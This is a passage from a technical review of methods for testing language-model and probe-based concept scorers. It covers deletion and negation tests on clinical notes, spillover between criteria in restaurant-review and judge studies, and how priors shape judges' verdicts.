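The first deletions left a notice in the text. In some notes, a program added a sentence claiming that the temporal cue was missing but left the original text intact. BERT answered all 89 of its notes of this kind before the sentence was added, and three afterward. Mistral answered 58.9% of its 579 before and none afterward. Since the original wording was unchanged, both systems were reacting to the added sentence. A tester who writes "symptom removed" into a note would have the same problem.

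Andrew then had Mistral delete the relation without leaving any notice. A program searched each edited note for dates, day numbers and words such as "after", and a separate call to Mistral tried to work out the order from the edited note alone. Notes without explicit cues went into a strict group if Mistral found no order, and into an implied-only group if it could still infer one from the wording. For comparison, Mistral also made "silent keep" versions, which changed the wording slightly but preserved the relation.

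This produced 507 accepted deletions, 238 of them strict, and 452 silent-keep notes. BERT's results cover only notes from patients outside its training data. In the table, an answer is correct if it matches the relation in the original note.

| System | Edit | Notes | Answered, before → after | Correct when answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | silent keep | 70 | 98.6% → 95.7% | 92.8% → 83.6% |
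| BERT | deletion, implied-only | 44 | 97.7% → 100% | 93.0% → 61.4% |
| BERT | deletion, strict | 37 | 100% → 100% | 94.6% → 56.8% |
| Mistral | silent keep | 452 | 72.3% → 72.1% | 88.1% → 85.0% |
| Mistral | deletion, implied-only | 269 | 65.1% → 68.8% | 85.1% → 38.4% |
| Mistral | deletion, strict | 238 | 75.6% → 27.7% | 83.9% → 51.5% |

BERT answered for every note after a silent deletion, although it had abstained on 99% of the notes with announced deletions. Its accuracy fell sharply, so the deleted evidence had affected which relation it chose but not whether it answered. It seems to have relied on whatever cues remained. In 20 of the 58 notes where one event had preceded the other, it now classified the events as overlapping.

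Mistral often declined to answer in the strict group, but still answered for 66 of the 238 notes. Not all of these answers are hallucinations, since about half matched the original relation. Always choosing the most common relation would match 35.4% of the full set, so some evidence may have survived. In the implied-only group, Mistral answered as often as before and was mostly wrong. Andrew suspects the remaining wording was weak or misleading, but did not trace individual cases.

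The same Mistral model edited the notes, judged the edits and was tested on them, because Andrew had no independent model available. The strict group therefore contains only notes from which Mistral, as judge, could not identify the relation, which makes it less surprising that Mistral often declined to answer when tested on them. BERT's failure to decline doesn't depend on this selection. Andrew prepared a sample for people to check but had not completed that check.

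### Judges that overlook missing facts

Fox and colleagues tested note checking, not concept scoring. Their judges read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, and had to find problems in the note. Fox and colleagues used language models to list the facts each transcript establishes, repaired the notes to match, and then made 500 flawed copies with one error each. Of these, 298 lacked a fact's main statement and 202 contained an added or altered statement.

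The metric is how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs, all using the same model, reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge sees one note and has no intact version to compare it with. Under that condition, the best design that returned a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission, barely more than the 6.5% of intact notes it flagged.

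Rewording the instructions, averaging eight answers and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an added claim gives the judge words to check against the transcript, whereas an omission leaves nothing in the note to check.

Splitting the search for omissions into closed questions worked better. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note contains each one. Flagging a note when a critical fact was missing caught 24.6% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. A single prompt that followed a similar procedure and gave the model room to reason caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. On a held-out set, giving a judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its result from 0.570 to 0.634, while asking about each fact separately raised it to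 0.786.

A concept scorer has an easier task, because its question already names the concept. Closed questions like "Does this note report chest pain?" helped the judges, so their poor results do not predict how scorers respond to deletions. The results apply more directly to checking the edits. A tester who uses a model to verify a deletion should ask whether the edited note still contains the concept rather than whether anything is missing.

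Fox and colleagues also found that the rule about critical facts flagged none of the 57 notes that still fully restated the deleted fact. They treat this as a failure because the fact was usually no longer under its proper heading. A concept scorer, however, would be correct to report the fact, since the text still states it.

### Concepts that the text denies

Deleting a concept from a text removes its name, but negating it usually leaves the name in place. Making both edits to a note that reports chest pain can distinguish several kinds of scorer.

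| Scorer | "Reports chest pain" | "Denies chest pain" | Sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | yes | no | not stated |
| Follows the keyword | yes | yes | not stated |
| Treats silence as denial | yes | no | no |
| Ignores the note | yes | yes | yes |

The scorer that follows the keyword passes the deletion test, so only the negation reveals its error. It would often be wrong on real notes. In the hospital records that *ClinicalBench* (2026) examined, 11.2% of mentions of medical concepts were explicit denials, and another 4.5% were possible, historical, conditional or hypothetical.

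Language models handle plain denials fairly well. *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (2025) extracts symptoms from the section of a clinical note that reviews the body one system at a time. All but the smallest of the tested models correctly classified more than 90% of symptoms as denied or not, and the best reached 96.5%. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on constructed claims about radiology reports. Jev got all 22 direct negations right but failed on a double negation, "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion."

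Less direct wording led to far more errors in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025). GPT-4o-mini answered questions about narrative clinical guidelines and was right on only 31.6% of those whose correct answer was "no". In one case it answered that dry needling gives extra benefit for neck pain, although the guideline stated that the treatment "provides no added benefit". GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the figure may not hold for current models.

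A pipeline can also lose a negation after the language model has read it correctly. *NSIDDx* reports 26 cases in which the step that matches symptoms to a standard vocabulary turned an explicit denial into the ordinary term for the symptom. The denied symptom then counted as evidence for a diagnosis. *ShifaMind* (2026) is a concept bottleneck model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. It relies on NegEx, a set of rules for spotting negated terms, to supervise its concept scores. If the rules miss an unusual denial, the model may learn to score the denied concept as present.

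### A "not stated" answer

The most direct remedy is to let the scorer answer that the text doesn't address the concept. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) uses the answers "yes", "no" and "not documented" for discharge summaries. "No" requires explicit negative evidence about the patient, so "no family history of cognitive impairment" doesn't count as a "no" for cognitive impairment. The prompt also tells the model not to answer "no" when the note doesn't mention the concept.

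Andrew's silent deletions showed that offering the option to decline isn't enough. The option also has a drawback, since Mistral declined 30% of the unedited notes. Andrew didn't run Mistral on the silent deletions without the option, so we can't tell from this study how much it helped.

The wording of the answer options also matters for implicit concepts. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 an example of an implicit concept and asked it to classify each concept as explicit, implicit or unrelated. They compared this with simply asking whether the concept was related to the note.

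| Answers offered | Real concepts found (of 352) | False reports (of 471) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, implicit or unrelated | 175 | 102 |
| Related or not | 85 | 86 |

The more detailed answers helped GPT-5 find 90 more real concepts, but it also made 16 more false reports. The plain question therefore led to fewer false reports by Yang and colleagues' own counts, although they write that it led to more. These rates don't apply to ordinary notes, because two earlier models had both classified the real concepts as unrelated.

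It is not always obvious whether a text denies a claim or doesn't address it. A chest report in the Jev study included the phrase "No acute osseous abnormality", meaning no new bone problem. Jev labeled this as contradicting a claim about a broken femur, but the correct label was "unaddressed", since a chest report doesn't cover the thigh. Instructions for a "not stated" answer need examples of such broad negative statements.

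### A required quotation

If the scorer has to quote its evidence, a program can catch some hallucinations by checking whether the quotation appears in the text. But a genuine quotation may not support the score. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether a note documented an old myocardial infarction (heart attack). It answered yes and cited the words "myocardial infarction", but the note only said that a current one could not be excluded and was less likely than another condition.

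Andrew required Mistral to give a quotation of at least 10 characters that a program could find in the note. On unedited notes, the quotations were usually relevant. When Mistral answered, they covered 85% of the reference evidence on average, although Mistral had helped to select that evidence. In another 421 notes, a program replaced a word or phrase such as "after" with a visible mask. Mistral still answered 331 of these and got 171 wrong, each time with a quotation that passed the check.

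*VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of colorectal cancer from clinical notes, therefore adds another check. After confirming that a quotation is in the note, it asks a language model whether the quotation supports the finding. This step is meant to reject phrases such as "denies rectal bleeding" and old entries for problems that have since resolved. Implied concepts often need more than one quotation. For example, no single drug in the earlier list establishes kidney failure.

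A stricter check hides the quoted passage and asks the question again, which is a small deletion test on each answer. An earlier version of Andrew's system used this check along with others and withheld 33 of 60 answers. The reported accuracies imply that about 22 of those were correct. The sample is small, and the results don't show which check was responsible. But a correct answer can easily fail the deletion test, because a note that gives the evidence twice still supports the answer after one passage is hidden.

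## Scores that move when something else is edited

A score can also be wrong by changing when its own concept has not. If a diner edits a review to complain about the lobster, the service score should not fall. A score is selective to the extent that it changes with edits to its own concept and not with edits to anything else.

### A response matrix

A tester can check how selective a set of scores is by scoring every concept after every edit. The table starts from the version of the running review with the friendly waiter, so that the service score has room to fall. Each row is an edit, each column is a concept scored from −1 to +1, and each cell gives the change in that score. The numbers are invented.

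| Edit | Food | Ambiance | Service | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster → terrible lobster | −1.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Excellent decor → shabby decor | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Friendly waiter → rude waiter | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Add "but a deafening room" | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Add "It was a Tuesday." | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Friendly waiter → my waiter was friendly | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

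In the first four rows, the diagonal cells show how each score responds to edits of its own concept. All the other cells show spillover, which is any change in a score after an edit aimed at something else. The terrible lobster edit lowered the service score by 0.6, which is 40% of the rude waiter edit's effect on that score. The rude waiter edit lowered the food score by only 0.1. A correlation between the two scores would hide this difference because it gives one number for the pair.

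The spillover comes from other concepts in the top four rows and from surface cues (text length and use of the first person) in the bottom two. Spillover from surface cues is easier to judge, because adding "my" gives no information about the service and any real effect is an error. Some of the spillover between concepts may be correct, since a deafening room arguably does make for worse ambiance.

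### Early tests on restaurant and laptop reviews

Aspect-based sentiment analysis classifies a text's opinion of one named aspect, such as the burgers. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, found that the field's most popular test sets could hardly detect spillover. In 79.6% of the restaurant examples and 83.9% of the laptop examples, all the aspects had the same sentiment as the target, so a model could answer correctly by judging the sentence as a whole.

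Xing and colleagues therefore edited the examples in three ways. They reversed the sentiment of the target ("Terrible burgers, but crispy fries"), reversed the sentiment of the other aspects ("Tasty burgers, but soggy fries"), or added up to three new aspects with the opposite sentiment to the target's. Two native speakers checked each edited text and corrected the roughly 8% that read badly. The table shows accuracy on the restaurant reviews before and after each edit. The starting figures differ because not every edit was possible for every review.

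| Model | Target reversed | Others reversed | Opposite aspects added | All versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-PT (best of nine) | 92.2% → 72.8% | 92.6% → 81.8% | 86.7% → 80.3% | 86.7% → 59.3% |
| BERT-Sent | 89.6% → 44.8% | 89.9% → 57.2% | 80.6% → 30.9% | 80.6% → 10.9% |
| Average of nine | 86.9% → 44.8% | 89.0% → 73.3% | 79.8% → 63.5% | 79.8% → 31.6% |

BERT-Sent, a control that never receives the name of the aspect, still reached 80.6% on the unedited reviews, only six points below the best model. High accuracy on that test set was therefore almost no evidence that a model could tell aspects apart. The last column exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a model gets credit only if it is right on the original and every edited version. A model that got each of four versions right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 66%.

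Adding edited reviews to the training data raised BERT-PT's figure in the last column from 59.3% to 74.6%. But it also raised BERT-Sent's from 10.9% to 45.8%, and BERT-Sent can't have learned to separate the aspects, because it is never given their names. It probably learned patterns in the edits, such as the added aspects coming last and having a different sentiment from the target. Some of BERT-PT's improvement may come from the same patterns, so anyone who trains a scorer on edited texts should test it on edits made by a different method.

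### Equally accurate probes with different spillover

Klein measured spillover in probes on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes score text using the models' activations rather than by prompting the models, so the spillover figures don't carry over directly to prompted scorers.

Each of the four settings has a target concept and one other property, the nuisance, that the edits change. For every setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, using several simple methods and activations from seven layers. The training correlation between concept and nuisance ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.9, for example, 90% of the training reviews with good service also had good food, and 90% of those with bad service had bad food. At 0.5, food and service were unrelated.

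The table shows spillover at a training correlation of 0.9. The measure is CF*_N*, the average shift after a nuisance edit as a share of the gap between the two target classes. The table includes only probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, meaning the 90% interval for the difference in AUROC lay within ±0.01.

| Target | Property edited | Qwen: probes | Qwen: CF*_N* | Gemma: probes | Gemma: CF*_N* |
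|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | first person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative sentiment | negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |

Rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the Qwen probes' service scores by 54% to 83% of the average difference between good and bad service. The biography probes had the widest relative spread of the Qwen probes. Picking one of the 65 equally accurate occupation probes at random could give a score that barely responds to the person's gender, or one that moves 42% of the way from nurse to surgeon when "she" becomes "he". Placebo edits had little effect, with a median absolute shift of 0.01 to 0.06.

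A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for the biographies, since 85% of the surgeons in the data are men and 91% of the nurses are women. But it is stronger than the natural correlation in the restaurant reviews, where the corresponding figures are 80% and 73%. At a training correlation of 0.7, the spillover from food in the most accurate Qwen probes was 0.15 to 0.54, so the spillover in probes trained on ordinary reviews probably lies between this range and the range at 0.9.

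Accuracy did not indicate which probes were selective. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and spillover ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews to +0.38 for Gemma on biographies. Gemma's more accurate probes thus tended to have less spillover on the reviews but more on the biographies.

Editing only the target concept doesn't reveal spillover either. The most accurate service probes all responded fully to service edits, with a CF*_T* of 0.84 to 1.19, so they would all have passed a test that only made the waiter rude or friendly. Their spillover from food, however, ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

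### Correlated training data and overlapping directions

Klein traces the spillover to two causes. The main one is correlation in the training data, which the two sentiment settings show well because both use the same kind of product review. In reviews generally, the first person is about equally common in negative (66%) and positive (68%) reviews, while negation is more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%). Yet when the training correlation was 0.9 for both, the median spillover was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The probes relied on whatever was correlated with the target in their own training sample, whether or not that correlation exists in reviews generally.

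The other cause is how the model represents the two properties. Suppose good service shifts the activations in direction *u* and good food shifts them in direction *v*. If *u* and *v* are similar, a probe that measures activations along *u* will also detect some of *v*. In the CEBaB reviews, the cosine between the two directions was 0.65 to 0.83, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

A simulation by Klein makes it possible to work out both effects for the simplest probe. The activations are *x* = *Tu* + *Nv* + noise, where *T* and *N* are 1 or 0 for good or bad service and food, and *u* and *v* have length 1. Let *ρ* be the training correlation and *k* the cosine between *u* and *v*. The simplest probe subtracts the average activations for bad service from those for good service, which gives the direction *u* + (2*ρ* − 1)*v*. Improving the food then raises the score by *k* + 2*ρ*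 − 1, and improving the service raises it by 1 + (2*ρ* − 1)*k*. The spillover is the ratio of the two:

CF*_N* = (*k* + 2*ρ* − 1) ÷ (1 + (2*ρ* − 1)*k*)

| | No overlap (*k* = 0) | Overlap (*k* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated in training (*ρ* = 0.5) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Correlated in training (*ρ* = 0.9) | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Either cause alone can produce large spillover. In the simulation, correlated training alone gave the standard probes a spillover of about 0.75, close to the 0.80 in the table. With uncorrelated training, increasing the overlap raised their spillover by more than 0.8 but changed their accuracy by at most 0.03.

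Real probes can have less spillover than the formula predicts. Logistic regression, which Klein also used, can weight the activations so that the part related to food cancels out. Despite the large overlap, the logistic probe chosen for its accuracy had a spillover of 0.13 on Qwen and about 0 on Gemma after training on uncorrelated restaurant reviews.

### Remedies for probes and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the target and the other property are unrelated. This brought the average shift to within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes in the biographies and product reviews. It worked less well for the service probes on Qwen, where the average shift was still 0.02 to 0.28. Scores for individual reviews also still shifted, with a median absolute shift of 0.25, but some rose and others fell, so most of the movement cancelled out in the average.

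The apparent drop in accuracy when the training data are decorrelated overstates the real loss. The best AUROC for service fell from 0.966 to 0.924 on Qwen and from 0.979 to 0.960 on Gemma, but the test data had the same correlation as the original training data. A probe gains accuracy on such test data by using the food, and that gain disappears when food no longer predicts service.

The larger drawback may be the loss of labelled data. If service and food ratings have a correlation of 0.9 and half the reviews report good service, 5% of reviews combine good service with bad food and 5% combine bad service with good food. Discarding reviews until the four combinations are equally common would leave 20% of the original set.

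Another remedy is to keep the same training data but choose among the probes differently. Klein tests them on texts where the two properties disagree, such as reviews with good service and bad food. On these, the most accurate Qwen service probes had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. This figure isn't enough on its own, because a score that rises whenever the food is bad would get a perfect 1 on such texts without measuring service.

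The third remedy erases the other property from the activations before fitting the probe. One estimates the direction in which the activations change with the food among reviews with the same service, then removes the component along that direction. The table compares the spillover of the probes that each procedure selects. Each cell lists Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Target and property edited | Most accurate probe | Best on disagreeing texts | Same, with erased probes available |
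|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Choosing by the disagreeing texts lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012, and adding the erased probes reduced the drop to at most 0.007. Erasing can lower AUROC more when the directions overlap, because it also removes the part of the service signal that points the same way as food. In the simulation, the remaining signal has length √(1 − *k*²), which is 0.71 when *k* is 0.7. Whether this loss matters depends on how strong the signal was compared with the noise.

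AUROC also falls more when the other property does predict the labels. For online comments labelled for toxicity, that property was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Choosing probes by the disagreeing texts, with erased probes among the candidates, cut the Qwen spillover from 0.43 to 0.15 and lowered AUROC by 0.034. For standard probes that read only the last token of each comment, the same selection rule cut spillover from 0.67 to 0.09 and lowered AUROC by 0.156. Klein reports these results only in an appendix, because few of the edits passed the filter.

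All three remedies need labels for the other property, so someone must first suspect that the property affects the score. For example, a service probe corrected for food may still respond to price.

### Prompted models that confuse criteria

A prompted scorer has no small training set that a tester could rebalance, and the underlying model may have learned its associations from any part of a vast collection of text. The most complete response matrix for prompted scorers covers models that are now dated. It comes from Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG stands for natural language generation). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained to evaluate text, on summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables.

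Hu and colleagues defined 11 aspects of quality and designed 18 edits, each meant to damage one aspect. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 texts, and the models scored the originals and the edited versions on every aspect. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores on seven of the aspects fell after six of the edits.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Simplicity | No contradiction | No hallucination | Informativeness |
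|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Change the order of sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Use uncommon phrases | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Add details not in the source | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
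| Contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |

The last row has the most spillover. A summary that contradicts its source may still be grammatical, but its grammar score fell by 2.78 points, about three quarters as much as the score for contradictions. GPT-3.5's coherence score fell by 2.91 points, compared with 0.15 when the sentences were out of order, so it responded much more to contradictions than to a loss of coherence.

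The confusion was only partial. With uncommon phrases, simplicity changed the most, as it should have, and no other score fell by more than 0.20. Misspellings also lowered the grammar and fluency scores much more than the informativeness score.

GPT-4 responded better than GPT-3.5 to edits to the aspect being scored but had more spillover, especially from grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus did worst on both measures. Hu and colleagues also ran the test with an empty criterion, and the scores still responded to grammar and contradictions. They conclude that the models have a default way of judging text that persists whatever criterion the prompt names. Telling the models to use only the given criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. Asking them to list the relevant problems first or check their evaluation afterwards generally didn't help much.

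The later study *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* keeps the text fixed and reverses the criterion, which compares two columns of the matrix that should have opposite answers. Across 1,000 health conversations, the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer that never mentions doctors satisfies neither "advises seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor". A small model, Mistral-7B, also wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them only qualitatively. Still, these issues would have to affect a great many cases to explain why more than two thirds of the verdicts stayed the same.

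*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language-model judges, treats the confusion of criteria such as fluency and relevance as a failure of discriminant validity.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives an example of scores for different criteria moving together. A large Qwen3 model had rated answers to about 61,000 prompts on four aspects, including helpfulness and truthfulness. The developers subtracted the averages for each prompt and each answering model, because an easy prompt or a strong model raises all four scores. The adjusted scores were still so closely correlated that the developers decided to score only helpfulness. That may be a sensible simplification, but testing whether the judge's scores can distinguish the aspects would require edits, such as making an answer false but equally helpful in other respects.

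### Scoring concepts separately

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences the marks for separate traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* estimates it from the correlation remaining between an essay's sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. Six inexpensive judges first scored five competencies in a single call, then scored each one in a separate call. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

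This was an exploratory test based on correlations, so it doesn't show how much spillover a given edit would cause. It does suggest rating one concept at a time with prompts like the one that Madsen and colleagues published, which can rate several at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language-model judges assess one criterion at a time in the main runs. This approach requires a separate call for every concept.

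Separate calls can't help if the model doesn't distinguish the concepts. Huang and colleagues compared the directions in which essay-scoring models' activations change when an essay gets worse on different criteria. In longer essays, the directions were partly distinct. Their average similarity was 0.49 for grammar and vocabulary, 0.39 for grammar and cohesion, and −0.10 for grammar and the relevance of the argument. In answers of about 47 words, the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable, although that result comes from only five essays per criterion.

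However, the scores were not selective even though the directions were distinct. Adding the direction for the wrong criterion raised the score almost as much as adding the right one. A model can therefore represent two concepts separately and still combine them when it gives a score.

### When spillover is correct

One objection is that concepts overlap in meaning, so a perfectly selective score would be wrong. A review saying that the lobster arrived cold because the waiter forgot it is evidence about both food and service. Hu and colleagues built this kind of overlap into their definitions by making grammar part of fluency. Misspellings should therefore lower both scores, and the 3.27-point fall in fluency in the table above is not an error.

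Asking people to rescore the edited texts settles how much of the spillover is legitimate. They rate each concept in the original and in the edited version without knowing which is which. The tester then subtracts the change in their ratings from the change in the scorer's. Applied to three cells of the response matrix, with invented human ratings, this gives:

| Edit | Score | Scorer's change | People's change | Unexplained |
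|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "but a deafening room" | Ambiance | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Friendly waiter → rude waiter | Ambiance | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Excellent lobster → terrible lobster | Service | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The noise edit's effect on the ambiance score is entirely legitimate, and the waiter edit's effect on it is partly legitimate. The lobster edit's effect on the service score is an error. The same subtraction also detects missing spillover. If people had lowered the ambiance rating for the deafening room and the scorer had not, the scorer would have missed part of what the edit changed.

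People's answers can differ from what the test designers expect. Forty annotators rescored a sample of the texts for Hu and colleagues, with four judgements for each item. They agreed with the expected pattern in 94.4% of cases when the definitions were detailed, and less often when the definitions were shorter. One exception was repetition, which the annotators largely ignored even though the detailed definition of fluency mentions it. If raters disagree about whether a forgotten lobster counts as bad service, the concept needs a clearer definition before anyone can attribute an unexpected score to a fault in the scorer.

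The ratings should be fine enough to show changes in degree. Klein used only food edits that left the majority label for service unchanged, but that label has just three possible values. A food edit could make a review less positive about the waiter without changing its "positive" service label, and part of the measured spillover would then reflect a real change in the review. The negation edits have a similar problem. In probes trained on uncorrelated data, removing a negation made the sentiment score more negative by 0.06 to 0.07 of the class gap. Klein suggests that replacing "not good" with "bad" sharpens the criticism, in which case the change in score was correct.

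Human raters are prone to halo effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared trained raters and models on the same two sets of essays. The raters' halo was 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, where the models' median was 0.19, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second, where the models' median was 0.37. People who rate food and service together may lower both after reading about a terrible lobster, and the scorer's spillover will then look legitimate. Having different people rate each concept reduces this risk, since someone asked only about the service has less reason to form an overall verdict on the restaurant.

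## Scores that follow the model's expectations

A language model's score for a concept can depend on its prior, meaning the score it would give before reading the relevant evidence. For example, if a restaurant is famous for slow service, a model may start with a high score for complaints about the waiters in its reviews. The prior may come from the restaurant's name, the wording of the question or the model's training data. If the prior is strong, the score may hardly change when an edit reverses the evidence.

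Using a prior can be reasonable when a text is ambiguous. "The waiter took his time" could be a complaint about a slow waiter or praise for an unhurried one, and knowing the restaurant helps a reader decide. The prior should be accurate for the texts being scored, and clear text should override it. A scorer relies too heavily on its prior if it labels a review as a complaint about the service even when the review describes the waiter as quick and kind.

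### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule specifies how far evidence should move a score. The odds of a concept are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the wording when the concept is present divided by its probability when the concept is absent. Suppose "the waiter took his time" is four times as likely in a review that complains about the service as in one that doesn't, and "the waiter gave us time" is a quarter as likely. An edit that replaces the first phrase with the second lowers the ratio from 4 to 1/4.

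| Prior | Score before | Score after | Fall in score | Fall in log-odds | Label with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.77 | yes → no |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 2.77 | yes → yes |

A prior of 0.50 means prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds fall from 4 to 1/4. A prior of 0.95 means prior odds of 19, so they fall from 76 to 4.75, still well above 1. In the second case the yes/no label doesn't change, and an edit test would record a missed change, even though the scorer gave the evidence the same weight in both cases.

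Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the prior cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The log-odds fall by ln 4 − ln ¼ = ln 16, or about 2.77. A tester with graded scores should therefore compare changes in log-odds as well as changes in the label. If the log-odds hardly move, the scorer isn't using the evidence. If they move as much as they do in neutral contexts, it is using the evidence but starting from a strong prior.

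With a cut-off of 0.5, this edit flips the label only if the prior is between 0.2 and 0.8. No single cut-off makes the label flip for both restaurants. With a cut-off of 0.95, it would flip for the restaurant with the bad reputation but not for the one with a prior of 0.50, because 0.80 and 0.20 are both below 0.95.

Log-odds are unreliable when scores are near 0 or 1. If a scorer rounds its answers to 0.99 and 0.83, the odds appear to fall by a factor of about 20 instead of 16, and a score of 1.00 has infinite odds. A number that a model writes in its answer also may not behave like a probability. With an open model, using the probabilities it assigns to possible answers avoids the rounding.

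A strong prior justifies an unchanged label only when the wording is ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer who wants to complain is 1,000 times less likely than other reviewers to call the waiter quick and kind. Even with a prior of 0.95 that the reviewer wants to complain, this wording should lower the odds from 19:1 to 19:1,000, for a score of about 0.02.

Deleting the mention of the waiter can give an estimate of the prior. If the scorer returns 0.95 for the shortened review, the odds are 19 to 1, and dividing the odds for each full version by 19 gives the scorer's ratio for each phrase. The estimate is rough, because not mentioning the service may itself be evidence about it.

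### Verdicts predicted from the criterion alone

The wording of a grading criterion may create an expectation about the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this with HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which clinicians wrote grading criteria. Four language models replied to the conversations, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each reply met the criteria. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone.

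The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on satisfied and violated criteria, so guessing yields 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because always predicting the more common verdict is right for 78% to 89% of items in the main set. Criteria the judge marked as violated tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

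This doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, and a criterion's wording would partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts. Likewise, someone who knew only the concept names "mentions the food" and "mentions the parking" could guess most of the correct scores for a set of restaurant reviews. To find out whether the judge relied on such expectations, the researchers had to reverse the evidence.

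### Reversing the response or the criterion

Mistral-7B wrote two responses for each of 500 conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B judged both responses, leaving 493 valid pairs.

| Judge's verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flip | 186 | 37.7% |
| Flip in the wrong direction | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 107 | 21.7% |
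| "Violated" both times | 112 | 22.7% |

The verdict stayed the same in 219 pairs, or 44.4%. (The paper's text gives 39.6%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

If an expectation based on the criterion had determined the verdicts, the two verdicts in a pair should have agreed more often than by chance. The judge accepted 59.4% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 39.6% of those meant to violate it. Two unrelated verdicts with these rates would agree in 0.594 × 0.396 + 0.406 × 0.604, or 48%, of pairs. The actual figure was slightly lower, at 44.4%, so the unchanged verdicts look more like weak or noisy judging than reliance on the criterion. Noise is plausible because the published settings list a temperature of 1.0, and the researchers don't report how often an unedited rerun changes a verdict. But errors by Mistral-7B could also mask a real effect, for instance if it sometimes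 swapped the two responses when writing them.

When the researchers reversed the criterion instead, most verdicts stayed the same. For answers by Gemma, the judge answered "violated" both times in 82.4% of all cases and "satisfied" both times in only 0.8%. For answers by Llama, the figures were 64.7% and 3.1%.

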